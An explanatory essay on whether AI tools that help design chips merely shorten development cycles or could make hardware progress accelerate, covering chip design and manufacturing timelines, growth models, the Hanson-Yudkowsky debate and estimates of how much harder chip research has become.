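# AI-Designed Chips: Shorter Development Cycles or Accelerating Hardware Progress

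## How a chip is designed and made, and how its progress is measured

Engineers now use AI systems to help design the chips that AI systems run on. The start-up Ricursive Intelligence claimed in its launch announcement, *World-Renowned AI Chip Design Pioneers Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini Secure $35M* (2025), that this can create a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips, those chips train better AI, and the better AI designs the next chips. It is unclear whether such a loop would make hardware improve at an ever-increasing rate, or would mostly deliver each chip sooner while the long-run rate of improvement stays about the same.

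OpenAI describes a longer version of the loop, in which efficient chips support better models, better models bring in customers, and the revenue pays for the next generation of hardware. In either version, the possible effect of faster chip design depends on how much of a chip's development is design and on what counts as a better chip.

### From specification to tape-out

*LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) describes chip design as staged refinement. Engineers start with a specification in ordinary language and turn it step by step into an exact description of hardware, and each version must mean the same thing as the one before it. They do nearly all of this work on computers, using electronic design automation (EDA) software to carry out or check the steps. Three suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, dominate the EDA market. To show why designers can't do without this software,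 Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) cite AMD's MI455X in *The EDA Primer*. That AI processor has 320 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up its logic, on 12 pieces of silicon.

Many designers of advanced chips own no factory and pay a foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan, to make their chips. They choose the foundry and the process node (a generation of manufacturing technology, such as TSMC's 3-nanometre class) early because that choice determines many later ones, as *How a chip is designed* explains. Planners set targets for power, performance and area (PPA). Architects then decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory will be beside them and how fast data can move between the two, and they simulate candidate arrangements before committing to one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, human engineers still make the fundamental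 decisions at this stage, even on projects where AI does much of the later work.

The next step is the register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies which values the circuit moves in each clock cycle, what arithmetic it performs on them, and where the results go. RTL resembles software, but it describes the circuit itself rather than instructions for it to run. Wong and colleagues estimate that in most large modern designs, the company writes only 20–30% of the RTL as custom logic and reuses or licenses the rest.

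Verification, which checks that the RTL matches the specification, often takes more effort than writing the RTL. In simulation, a program feeds the design millions of random but legal inputs and compares the outputs with those of a reference model. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input, though the proof engines run out of capacity on circuits with wide data paths. Engineers track which lines of code and which situations their tests have covered. Wong and colleagues report that about 90% of the test cases take little time, while the rest can take weeks of specially written tests. The team then freezes the RTL and allows only bug fixes.

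Estimates of this burden are fairly close, though they measure different things. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people working on chip projects, found that verification takes roughly half of project time. *Design Conductor* (2026), which describes an AI agent that designed a processor, cites a common estimate of over half of total spending, and Wong and colleagues put the figure at up to 70% of effort. PC Gamer reported that verification is the "long pole" at Nvidia, the task that determines how long it takes to get from a working model of the chip to a finished design. Engineers check so carefully because they can't patch a circuit after it is manufactured. A single set of masks, the stencils through which light prints the circuit, costs more than $30 million for a 2-nanometre chip, according to *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026).

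Physical design turns the code into geometry:

- **Synthesis** translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, using a library of ready-made cells for the chosen process.
- **Floorplanning** assigns each large block a region of the chip.
- **Placement** gives each of millions of cells a position.
- **Routing** wires the cells together, through as many as 19 layers of metal in a high-performance AI processor.

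Timing constrains all of these steps. A signal has to get through the slowest path in the circuit within one clock cycle, so if that path takes 0.2 nanoseconds, the clock can't run faster than 5 gigahertz. Poor placement lengthens wires and delays signals, so the tools resize gates or move cells and recheck the timing. Some failures require engineers to go back and revise the RTL.

The layout must satisfy the foundry's thousands of geometric rules, still match the netlist, and meet its timing and power limits. Once checks confirm all of this, the company sends the foundry a file describing the shapes on each layer of the chip. This step is called tape-out because designers once sent the file on magnetic tape.

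### From tape-out to service

Once the design is finished, most of the work is physical. The foundry makes the masks and takes silicon wafers through thousands of processing steps. A precision saw then cuts each wafer into separate dies, according to the trade association ECIA, and an assembly plant mounts them in packages that connect them to the rest of the system. Packaging is more complicated for AI chips. A lithography machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, so designers who want more silicon than that join several dies in one package. An AI processor such as the MI455X also integrates stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

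Software teams write drivers and firmware months before the chip exists. To do this, they load the RTL onto emulators, large arrays of reprogrammable chips that run the design about 1,000 times faster than simulation on an ordinary processor.

Engineers call the first chips back from the factory A0 silicon. They test them on special boards, work around some faults in firmware, and stress them at high temperature to find early failures (burn-in). Faults that firmware cannot work around require a respin, which means a corrected layout, new masks and another manufacturing run. A respin adds months and tens of millions of dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. Respins are normal. In the Siemens survey, only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported success with first silicon in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens sells verification tools and the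 2026 figure rests on about 320 people, so the exact percentages call for some caution. But the survey recruited respondents the same way both times, and Wong and colleagues also write that A0 rarely goes into production.

Once a version passes, the foundry still has to raise the yield (the share of chips that work) and increase production volume. This takes longer than making a wafer, according to a Semiconductor Industry Association article that EMSNow republished.

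### How long it takes

The design stages overlap and repeat so much that engineers tend to give one duration for all of them. In *A Sketch of How to Move Towards an End-to-End AI-Automated Chip Design*, Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, says designing a custom chip takes hundreds of person-years. The table lists his figure for elapsed time alongside those for the later stages.

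| Stage | Where the work happens | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, RTL, verification and physical design | On computers | 1–2 years | Dean |
| Verification alone | On computers | About half of project time, overlapping the rest | Siemens |
| Tape-out to first silicon | Mask shop and foundry | 8–12 weeks | Wong and colleagues |
| Wafer fabrication, advanced process | Foundry | Up to 14–20 weeks | EMSNow |
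| Final assembly and test | Packaging plant | 4–8 weeks | ECIA |
| Burn-in | Test laboratory | 72–168 hours | Wong and colleagues |
| Raising yield and volume | Foundry | About 24 weeks | EMSNow |
| Tape-out to production, with no respin | Foundry, laboratory and computers | 9–12 months | Tom's Hardware |

The two wafer figures are not very consistent. Elsewhere in their article, Wong and colleagues give three to four months for fabrication. For a leading-edge AI chip the longer figures seem safer, although a customer can pay for priority lots that save several weeks.

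Adding one to two years of design to the 9–12 months after tape-out gives 21 to 36 months. That roughly matches the totals quoted in the industry, though these don't all cover the same stages. Dean (2019), in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, gave 18 to 24 months from the start of a project to chips installed in a data centre. *Design Conductor* gives 18 to 36 months and well over $400 million to bring a leading-edge design to market, but presents these figures as common knowledge, not as measurements. Converge Digest reported that Amin Vahdat, Google's head of infrastructure, put the time from concept to deployment across the company's whole fleet at two to three years. On these numbers, the work done on computers before tape-out takes between half and three-quarters of the schedule, and even instantaneous design would leave most of a year of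 manufacturing and testing.

Better tools may not shorten the schedule if chips grow more complicated at the same time. Wong and colleagues put the growth of chip complexity at roughly 50% a year and the growth of design productivity at about 20%. If both hold, the effort needed to design each new chip rises by 25% a year (1.5 divided by 1.2), and a company needs a further 25% gain in productivity, or 25% more engineers, to stay on the same schedule.

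Development time is also different from the release interval, the time between one product generation and the next. Meta (2026) writes that the industry typically launches a new AI chip every one to two years, and that it can release its own every six months or less because it builds on modular, reusable designs. Neither figure measures how long a single chip took to develop. If a company has two teams that each take two years per chip, it can release a chip every year by staggering their start dates. With four teams it could release one every six months, but each chip would still take two years.

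### Measures of progress

Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre. Apple's A17 phone chip has 183 million. Density depends heavily on the foundry's process, so AI tools for circuit design affect it less directly than any other measure.

Operations per second measures how fast a chip does arithmetic. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running trained neural networks, had a peak of 92 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers. A chip reaches its peak only when data arrive fast enough to keep every arithmetic unit busy, which is why *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* (2025) treats peak speed and achieved utilisation as separate goals. The number format also matters, because multipliers for shorter formats need less circuitry. Dean gives the number of adder circuits in one multiplier as 576 for standard 32-bit numbers and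 64 for bfloat16, a shorter format that Google designed for machine learning. A designer who switches to the shorter format can fit far more multipliers into the same area, which raises operations per second without changing transistor density. Part of that gain is real, because neural networks tolerate low precision, but the two chips' figures count operations of different precision.

Performance per watt is speed divided by power. It matters because electricity and cooling limit how many chips a data centre can run. The first TPU improved more on this measure than on speed. By Dean's figures, it was on average about 15 to 30 times faster than contemporary processors, and its operations per watt were about 30 to 80 times higher. It must therefore have drawn less power, roughly half as much or less if the ends of the two ranges correspond. Someone summarising that chip's progress could justify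 a factor of either 15 or 80.

Price-performance is computing performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation. If a new chip is twice as fast as the old one but three times the price, price-performance falls by one-third. This is probably the best measure to track for a loop that depends on budgets, as OpenAI's does, because it determines how much computing a given sum buys.

Moore's law is the observation, which Gordon Moore made in 1965 and revised in 1975, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades, chip speed also grew exponentially, meaning by a roughly constant percentage each year. Dean, drawing on the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson, reports that the performance of general-purpose processors doubled every 1.5 years from 1985 to 2003 (about 59% a year) and every 2 years from 2003 to 2010 (about 41% a year). Growth then slowed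 so much that they expected the next doubling to take 20 years. For specialised AI chips, by contrast, *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* reports a roughly thousandfold gain in throughput and energy efficiency over ten years, or about one doubling a year.

According to Tom's Hardware, the big EDA vendors released AI-enhanced tools only in the early 2020s. The whole processor record and about half of the AI-chip record therefore predate these tools. A new AI chip with twice the performance of last year's would match the existing trend, whereas acceleration would mean that the time between doublings keeps shrinking.

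## What shorter design cycles can do to the rate of progress

Chip performance grew exponentially for decades on human design schedules, so exponential growth and shorter cycles are not alternatives. A shorter cycle can leave the growth rate unchanged, raise it once, or keep raising it, depending on how much each generation improves on the one before.

### Gain per generation and time per generation

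Suppose each generation of chips multiplies performance by g, and generations come T years apart. In t years there are t/T generations, so performance rises by a factor of g^(t/T). Written as continuous growth, e^(rt), that gives the growth rate

r = ln(g)/T

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a line of chips that doubles in performance every 24 months, r is 0.693/2, or about 0.347, and performance rises by e^0.347 − 1, about 41% a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI systems that improve AI, uses an equivalent formula for the doubling time, T/log₂(g). By that formula, a loop that doubles its input in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two.

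The table starts from the 24-month doubling and changes the gain, the interval or both.

| Case | Gain per generation | Interval | Growth per year | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2x | 24 months | 41% | 4x | 32x |
| Same gain, half the interval | 2x | 12 months | 100% | 16x | 1,024x |
| Smaller gain, half the interval | 1.41x | 12 months | 41% | 4x | 32x |
| One-off gain | 2.83x once, then 2x | 24 months | 41% after the jump | 5.7x | 45x |
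| Interval halves every time | 2x | 24, 12, 6, 3 … months | 41%, 100%, 300%, 1,500% … | Infinite | None |

Halving the interval at an unchanged gain doubles r. The result is a faster exponential, with a higher yearly percentage that then stays constant.

Halving the time between chip generations from two years to one may not change the long-run rate of progress. If each chip is only 1.41x better than the last (the square root of 2), it takes two generations to match the old doubling. Customers get part of each improvement a year sooner, but after ten years their chips are no better than they would have been on the old schedule.

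The two outcomes differ in where the improvement comes from. Some of it comes from new foundry processes and memory types, which arrive at the same time however often a company releases chips, so releasing twice as often just divides that improvement into smaller steps. Other improvement comes from finishing a chip and learning from it, as when engineers find that part of the circuit sat idle and use the area for something else next time, and this kind increases with more generations. Real chips improve in both ways, so the likely gain per generation after halving the interval is between 1.41x and 2x. At 1.6x every 12 months, for instance, growth would be 60% a year. A company on a six-month schedule like Meta's needs to improve each chip by only 1.19x to match the base rate.

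A one-off gain makes later chips better without changing the long-run rate of progress. Suppose a new tool makes one generation 2.83x better than its predecessor instead of 2x, and later generations go back to doubling. Every later chip is then 1.41x better than it would have been, which amounts to a constant lead of one year. On a chart that covers only a few years around the jump, readers could easily mistake it for a new trend.

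### When the interval keeps shrinking

If the interval between doublings of performance starts at 24 months and halves each time, the sum 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … approaches 48 months and never exceeds it, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. At each release, t months from the start, performance is 48/(48 − t) times its original level, which gives 2x at month 24, 4x at month 36, 8x at month 42 and 16x at month 45.

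*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described this series in 1985. He supposed that AI supplied the labour behind Moore's law. Each doubling of computing speed would then double the speed of the researchers and halve the wait for the next doubling. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* gives Solomonoff's fuller version, which includes spending on AI. That spending adds machine researchers to a fixed number of human ones, and the price of computing halves faster as the total number of researchers grows. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human field, the model reaches infinity in under five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth more than 21.

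The accelerating line is behind the plain 12-month schedule for most of its short span. The 12-month schedule reaches 8x at month 36, and the accelerating line gets there six months later. So a high growth rate isn't evidence of acceleration.

Nobody in this literature seems to expect performance to become infinite, but a model in which it does so by a finite date can still describe the years before something unmodelled intervenes. It is more useful to ask what would have to be true for growth to follow the model that far. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that, when improvement comes in discrete generations, performance can become infinite by a finite date only if the intervals between generations shrink towards zero, and fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If the intervals are 24, 12, 8, 6 months and so on (24 divided by the number of the generation), growth keeps accelerating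 but never reaches an end date, because the sum has no limit. Ten generations take almost six years and a hundred take a little over ten.

According to the paper, the intervals are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. If they reach a minimum length, and each generation still brings the same proportional gain, growth settles at a faster exponential rate. For example, suppose each interval is 10% shorter than the last but can't go below 12 months, and each generation still doubles performance. Growth climbs from 41% a year to 100% over about ten years, then stays there. An observer partway through those ten years would see real acceleration but couldn't tell from the curve what the maximum growth rate would be.

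Growth could also accelerate with a fixed time between generations if the gain per generation kept rising, for example from 2x to 3x to 4x. It could become extremely fast, but it couldn't reach infinity by any given date, because only a finite number of generations would fit before then.

### Development time and release interval

T in the formula is the release interval. AI design tools act first on development time, which is a different quantity wherever teams overlap.

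A company that needs 36 months to develop a chip and releases one every 12 months has three projects running at any moment. If development falls to 18 months and the company keeps its yearly release, it needs half as many projects at once, and each chip reflects more recent knowledge. A chip that ships in January 2030 after a 36-month project rests on decisions from January 2027, when engineers had to guess what AI models would need three years later. With an 18-month project, engineers would make those decisions in July 2028.

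At the base rate, those 18 months give a gain of 2^(18/24), or about 1.7x. This figure assumes that a chip's performance depends entirely on what engineers knew when the project began, and that their knowledge improves by 41% a year regardless of project length. The first assumption probably overstates the gain, because teams adopt some ideas midway and choose a process node that the foundry has already planned years ahead. If only half of the growth depends on knowledge at the start of the project, the gain is about 1.3x. But specialised AI chips have improved by roughly one doubling a year, and at that rate the full 18 months would give a gain of 2.8x.

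In all of these versions, the gain is one-off. If L is the development time, a chip released at time t reflects the knowledge of time t − L, so its performance is proportional to e^(r(t − L)). Shortening L multiplies the performance of every later chip by the same constant but doesn't change the growth rate r. The total gain is also limited, because L can't fall below zero. Even if a company could eliminate all 36 months, it would gain only 2^(36/24), or 2.8x, at the base rate.

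If development time falls steadily from 36 to 18 months over three years, performance grows by about 68% a year during that period and then drops back to 41%. Anyone who measured growth only during the transition would mistake the temporary increase for a faster long-term exponential.

The feedback loop from AI to chips and back has its own duration, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time. It runs from the moment a chip enters service, and AI running on it can help with design, to the moment the resulting new chip enters service. Staggered teams do not shorten it. With three teams on 36-month projects a new chip arrives every year, but a team that begins work on the day a chip enters service still delivers three years later. A company could therefore double its release rate by hiring and leave the loop as slow as before. (This count is somewhat strict, since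 a team can move its design software to newer computers halfway through a project.)

Faster design shortens the loop, but each pass still takes at least the 9–12 months between tape-out and production. If each pass doubled performance and took 9 months, performance would grow about 150% a year. That is far above the base rate, but the growth rate would not keep rising unless the gain per pass rose or manufacturing time fell.

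### Researchers who run on their own chips

People disagreed about whether such a loop would accelerate even before AI could design much. Hanson (1996) quoted an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list. Yudkowsky wrote that computing power doubles every two years of researchers' experienced time, so it would become infinite four years after computers matched human researchers. Hanson, an economist, objected that computing power is not the same thing as intelligence. Yudkowsky (1998) later explained that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, and that it did not describe a plausible situation.

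Yudkowsky returned to the subject with more care in the blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). It begins with money. A friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. His income rises by half a percent and stays there. His past earnings have increased his present earnings, so there is feedback of a sort, but it happened once. If he instead puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, his holdings follow

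dy/dt = 0.8 × 0.05 × y

and grow as $100,000 × e^(0.04t), doubling about every 17 years. Between the two cases lies a friend who invests 0.1% of everything he earns. Yudkowsky grants that this is a lasting loop, but one so weak that any stronger process would outrun it.

He also proposes testing the strength of a loop by giving the friend an unexpected $10,000 and seeing how his later earnings change. If the friend buys a fixed $100 of bonds a year regardless, the windfall has no long-term effect, but if he habitually invests half of any money he comes across, it raises his income from then on.

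An AI tool that speeds up chip design once is like the single bond. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that optimises itself. It runs faster afterwards, but a second pass adds nothing. In the bond analogy, reinvestment turns the friend's steady income into exponential growth. Chip performance already grows exponentially, so a feedback loop in chip design would have to make it grow faster than exponentially to change the type of growth.

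For this, Yudkowsky imagines that the researchers are themselves software and run on the chips they design. Let y be the amount of time the researchers have experienced. Moore's law makes computing speed an exponential function of research time, which in suitable units is e^y. With human researchers, experienced time and calendar time pass at the same rate, and the result is ordinary exponential growth. Researchers who run on the chips experience time in proportion to the chips' speed, so

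dy/dt = e^y

Rearranging this to e^(−y) dy = dt and integrating gives y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant that depends on the starting point. Computing speed is then 1/(C − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches C. If speed originally doubled every 18 months, C is about 26 months. Counting in whole doublings of 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on gives 36 months, because the researchers have to wait for each doubling to finish before they speed up. Real chips come in generations, so the 36-month count is the closer analogy.

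For the equation to hold, Yudkowsky assumes that the customers, investors and factory workers also run on the chips, that their robots speed up at the same rate, and that physical limits are still distant. He calls the scenario not the tiniest bit realistic. If robots and sensors lag behind, he says, their speed has to replace computing speed in the equation, because experiments and production would then limit the rate of progress. This matters a lot for real chips because their wafers take months to make, no matter how fast anyone thinks.

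He distinguishes ordinary chip companies from his scenario. "Intel's engineers running on computers is not like Intel's engineers using computers," he wrote, and he guessed that faster desktop machines would barely change Intel's pace. AI agents that design chips fall between the two. Unlike Intel's engineers in 2008, they run on the chips, but they do only some of the work and don't make the foundry faster.

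### Loops that do not accelerate

In comments reprinted with the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson replied that "recursive" could mean two different things. One was accelerating growth, and he said nobody had yet established that researchers who speed up their own research are recursive in that sense. The other was a loop of factors that each help the next one grow. He accepted that such loops exist but said that some of them do not accelerate. He added that Yudkowsky's equation leaves out items that even the simplest growth models usually include.

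Feedback loops can produce exponential growth without making the growth rate rise over time. Sandberg describes a model in which the speed of technological progress V is proportional to world knowledge W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V. Together, these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, where c₁ and c₂ are the two constants of proportion, so knowledge grows exponentially. Adding more loops of this kind doesn't change that. Sandberg shows that an economy where every industry buys inputs from the others and they reinvest all their output also grows exponentially, at a single rate set by all the links together. Stronger links make that rate higher, but it stays constant over time.

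Growth accelerates only if each improvement raises the percentage growth rate that follows it. This happens for Yudkowsky's researchers because faster chips speed up everything they do, while each further doubling takes no more research time than the last. He allows that the second condition might not hold, since Moore's law might slow down or chips might stall for ten years before the next breakthrough. The same substitution would still apply, and during a stall computing speed would stay flat until the researchers had experienced those ten years.

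Yudkowsky answered that by adding a recursion he meant replacing a process that depends on time, y = F(t), with one that depends on its own accumulated output, dy/dt = F(y). This differed from both of Hanson's readings. The result need not explode. Where F is flat or bounded, he wrote, progress "can bottleneck for a billion years". Asked how this applied to a real company, he fell back on a version of the windfall test, which is to give the company far more or far less computing power and see whether its progress changes tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson said he didn't know where Yudkowsky would draw the line between the two.

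The disagreement was mainly about which real processes the equation fits, and Yudkowsky concedes in his reply that a loop alone proves little. His test still seems right for chip design because it measures the size of the effect. But it would have to be repeated, because a large response to the first increase in computing power could reflect either a one-off gain or acceleration, and only similar responses to later increases would distinguish the two.

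A few days later, Hanson summarized economic history as dozens of factors that tend to develop together, with several feedback loops among them. Growth still usually remains exponential, and only occasionally shifts to a faster exponential. He wrote that a modeller can easily derive growth to infinity by picking two factors that speed each other up and omitting everything else, but a real loop has to outweigh all the effects that dampen it.

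### Accelerating returns and ordinary exponentials

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argues instead that progress in computing has accelerated. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950 (26% a year), every two years from 1950 to 1966 (41% a year), and every year by the time he wrote (100% a year).

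Kurzweil gives two causes. People use the more capable methods from one stage of technology to create the next, and they devote more resources to improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. The second cause makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth. Unlike growth in Yudkowsky's equation, this growth does not become infinite at a finite date, and Kurzweil says that growth rates remain finite.

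Sandberg notes that knowledge and technology alone produce only the plain exponential above in Kurzweil's model. The growth rate rises because Kurzweil multiplies by computing resources, which are assumed to grow exponentially regardless of what happens in the model. Sandberg finds it unclear why those resources should grow at a fixed rate when the knowledge they produce should enlarge the economy that pays for them. With any such feedback, the model would reach infinity at a finite date. The double exponential therefore depends on a not very natural assumption about funding. This also means that growth can accelerate because budgets rise, even if design tools do not improve.

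Kurzweil's data are better evidence of accelerating progress than his law is. They show that the growth rate of a measure close to price-performance rose over most of a century. But they give only three growth rates, based on 49 machines he picked for being famous, and the later record doesn't obviously continue the pattern. Improvement in general-purpose processors has since slowed a great deal, while AI chips have only matched the last of his three rates. These later figures measure speed rather than speed per dollar, so the comparison is loose.

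In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten argues that exponential growth is common and not in itself an explosion. A bank account that pays 1% a year grows exponentially and takes about 70 years to double. He says computing is remarkable for how fast it has grown, about 60% a year for roughly fifty years, which multiplied capacity around ten billion times. For growth to become infinite, the doubling time would have to keep shrinking to zero, and he knows of no theoretical reason to expect that. He says almost nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially.

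That last claim is too strong. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that human population once grew by 0.001% a year, later by 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Economic output shows a similar long-run rise, although neither can speed up forever. According to Sandberg, Hanson fitted this kind of history with a few separate exponentials, which matched the data better than a single accelerating curve. In Hanson's fit, world output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry, with fairly quick transitions in between. The growth rate still rose enormously on this reading, but in rare steps instead of continuously.

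Felten is right about the shape of the curve, but the rate still matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up of AI research could be dangerous, since each year would bring a decade of progress. If chip performance grew by a steady 100% a year instead of 41%, it would be 32 times as high after ten years.

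## When better chips speed up chip research enough to accelerate growth

The researchers in Yudkowsky's scenario accelerate because each doubling of chip speed takes them the same amount of research as the last. Real chip companies have needed more research for every doubling. Whether better chips would make growth accelerate therefore depends on how much research they add and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

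### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation often describe technological progress with the equation

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of the hardware, for instance its performance per dollar, and L is the research effort that goes into improving it. The exponent λ measures how well extra effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.75, they make it only 1.7 times as fast, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the hardware gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

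(1/A) · dA/dt = L^λ · A^(−β)

Suppose L stays fixed. If β is 0, the growth rate is constant, so progress is exponential. If β is above 0, growth slows as A rises. With β = 0.2, each doubling takes 2^0.2 (about 1.15) times as long as the one before. A line of chips that took 24 months for its first doubling would take 48 months for its sixth.

An industry can offset the slowdown by expanding its research. If effort grows at a rate n, growth in quality settles at λn/β, where the extra effort exactly balances the extra difficulty. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, effort that grows 7% a year sustains growth of 35% a year. (These are continuous rates, so 35% is the familiar doubling every two years.)

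Suppose AI systems do all the research. A fixed budget buys computing power in proportion to A, so AI labour also grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates when λ is greater than β. Yudkowsky's equation is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies the same formula to AI software, where more efficient programs let the same computers run more AI researchers. In its example, λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, software progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

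Chip research needs human engineers, test wafers and factory time as well as AI labour. Let s be AI labour's share of research input, meaning that 1% more AI labour raises total research effort by s%. If the other inputs stay fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(sλ−β), and growth accelerates when sλ is greater than β. The table uses λ = 1, β = 0.2 and a first doubling of 24 months.

| AI share of research input, s | sλ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until the model reaches infinity |
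|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 15% longer | Never |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 7% longer | Never |
| 0.2 | 0 | Same length | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 19% shorter | 10.7 years |
| 1 | 0.8 | 43% shorter | 4.7 years |

A share of 0.1 is too small for the loop to accelerate growth by itself, but it still raises the growth rate. If the other inputs keep growing by 7% a year, the long-run growth rate becomes 0.9 × 7% / (0.2 − 0.1), or 63%, instead of 35%. The time between doublings eventually falls from 24 months to about 13 and stays there. The change is slow, and a doubling still takes about 19 months after ten years. This long transition to a faster exponential looks like acceleration.

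### How much harder each doubling has become

The main historical evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues, a 2017 working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. The paper examines how much research it took to keep Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014.

For output, they assumed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years throughout. For input, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired. This method accounts for some of the variation in talent, since less able researchers are usually paid less and so count for less.

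On this measure, research effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed about the same, so research productivity, the percentage improvement per unit of effort, fell by a factor of 18. It fell 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Dividing that rate, rounded to 7%, by the 35% yearly growth in transistor counts gives the paper's estimate of β for semiconductors, 0.2.

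This was the lowest β among the industries studied. The estimate was 3.4 for the whole American economy and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn. Research productivity fell quickly in semiconductors mainly because the industry expanded its research so fast and used up the easier improvements sooner. Chips are therefore an unusually favourable case for a feedback loop. In an industry with a β of 3.4, even full automation would fall far short of the threshold unless λ were well above 1.

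The estimate depends on which research is counted. Companies spend much of their research budgets on things other than transistors, so Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much went to semiconductors. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. Their narrow measure counts each company's research spending in proportion to the share of its patents that are for semiconductors. One of their broader measures counts all research by specialised chip companies and gives less weight to conglomerates and to newer firms that focus on products such as memory. When λ = 1, β is also the smallest share of research input that AI labour would have to supply for growth to accelerate, so the last column below gives both values.

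| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Fall per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow measure | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 |
| Broad measure, less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 |
| Intel alone, narrow measure | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 |

The Intel figure is a poor guide to the industry because much of the increase reflects Intel's growth into a very large company. In 1971 it was small, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending. In the other rows, the threshold is between 14% and 22%.

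The assumed value of λ has little effect on the threshold, which depends only on the ratio of λ to β. The historical record fixes that ratio, though not λ or β separately. Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ was 1. When they tried 0.75 instead, the yearly fall in research productivity shrank to about three-quarters of its size, which lowers β to about 0.15. Because λ is lower too, AI would still have to supply about a fifth of the input (0.15 divided by 0.75).

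### Doubts about the measure

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold over the same period.

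This is a fair criticism of the paper's title, and Bloom and colleagues say a more accurate one might be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But the criticism doesn't change β. In the growth equation with λ = 1, the number of transistors gained per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β), and the percentage gained per researcher is proportional to A^(−β). When β is about 0.2, a 64,000-fold increase in the first and an 18-fold decrease in the second describe the same history. Acceleration means a rising percentage growth rate, so Bloom and colleagues' percentage definition is the useful one here.

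Guzey and colleagues also show how four assumptions could wipe out the 18-fold rise in effort:

- Leaving out research on things other than semiconductors cuts it to 8-fold, as in the narrow measure.
- If half the remaining research went into products such as solar cells and sensors, the rise would be 4-fold.
- If talented people moved to software and the average chip researcher became a quarter as productive, there would be no rise at all.
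- If large, ageing companies also made their researchers half as effective, ideas would have become easier to find.

They offer this as an exercise and think it extremely unlikely that the research needed for a doubling stayed constant. The talent adjustment seems the weakest to me because dividing by wages already partly corrects for talent. With only the first two adjustments, β would be about 0.09, which would make acceleration easier because AI would need to supply only 9% of research input. Anyone who thinks chip research has not become much harder should therefore expect a stronger effect from the feedback loop.

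A re-analysis on the blog Nintil, by contrast, concluded that the original result stood. Its author questioned the mix of companies, which included some that had probably never made a record-setting processor, and Intel's weight in the total. The rival chip designer AMD had improved its processors far more per dollar of research than Intel had, so perhaps Intel was just getting worse at research. He then counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, to separate shrinking transistors from designing circuits. Their research effort still rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015.

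An 8-fold rise in 20 years is about 10% a year, roughly twice the rate in Bloom and colleagues' narrow measure. It implies a β of about 0.3. TSMC was still young in 1995, so part of the increase probably came from winning business from other manufacturers. Even so, the increase makes it hard to argue that the difficulty comes only from Intel.

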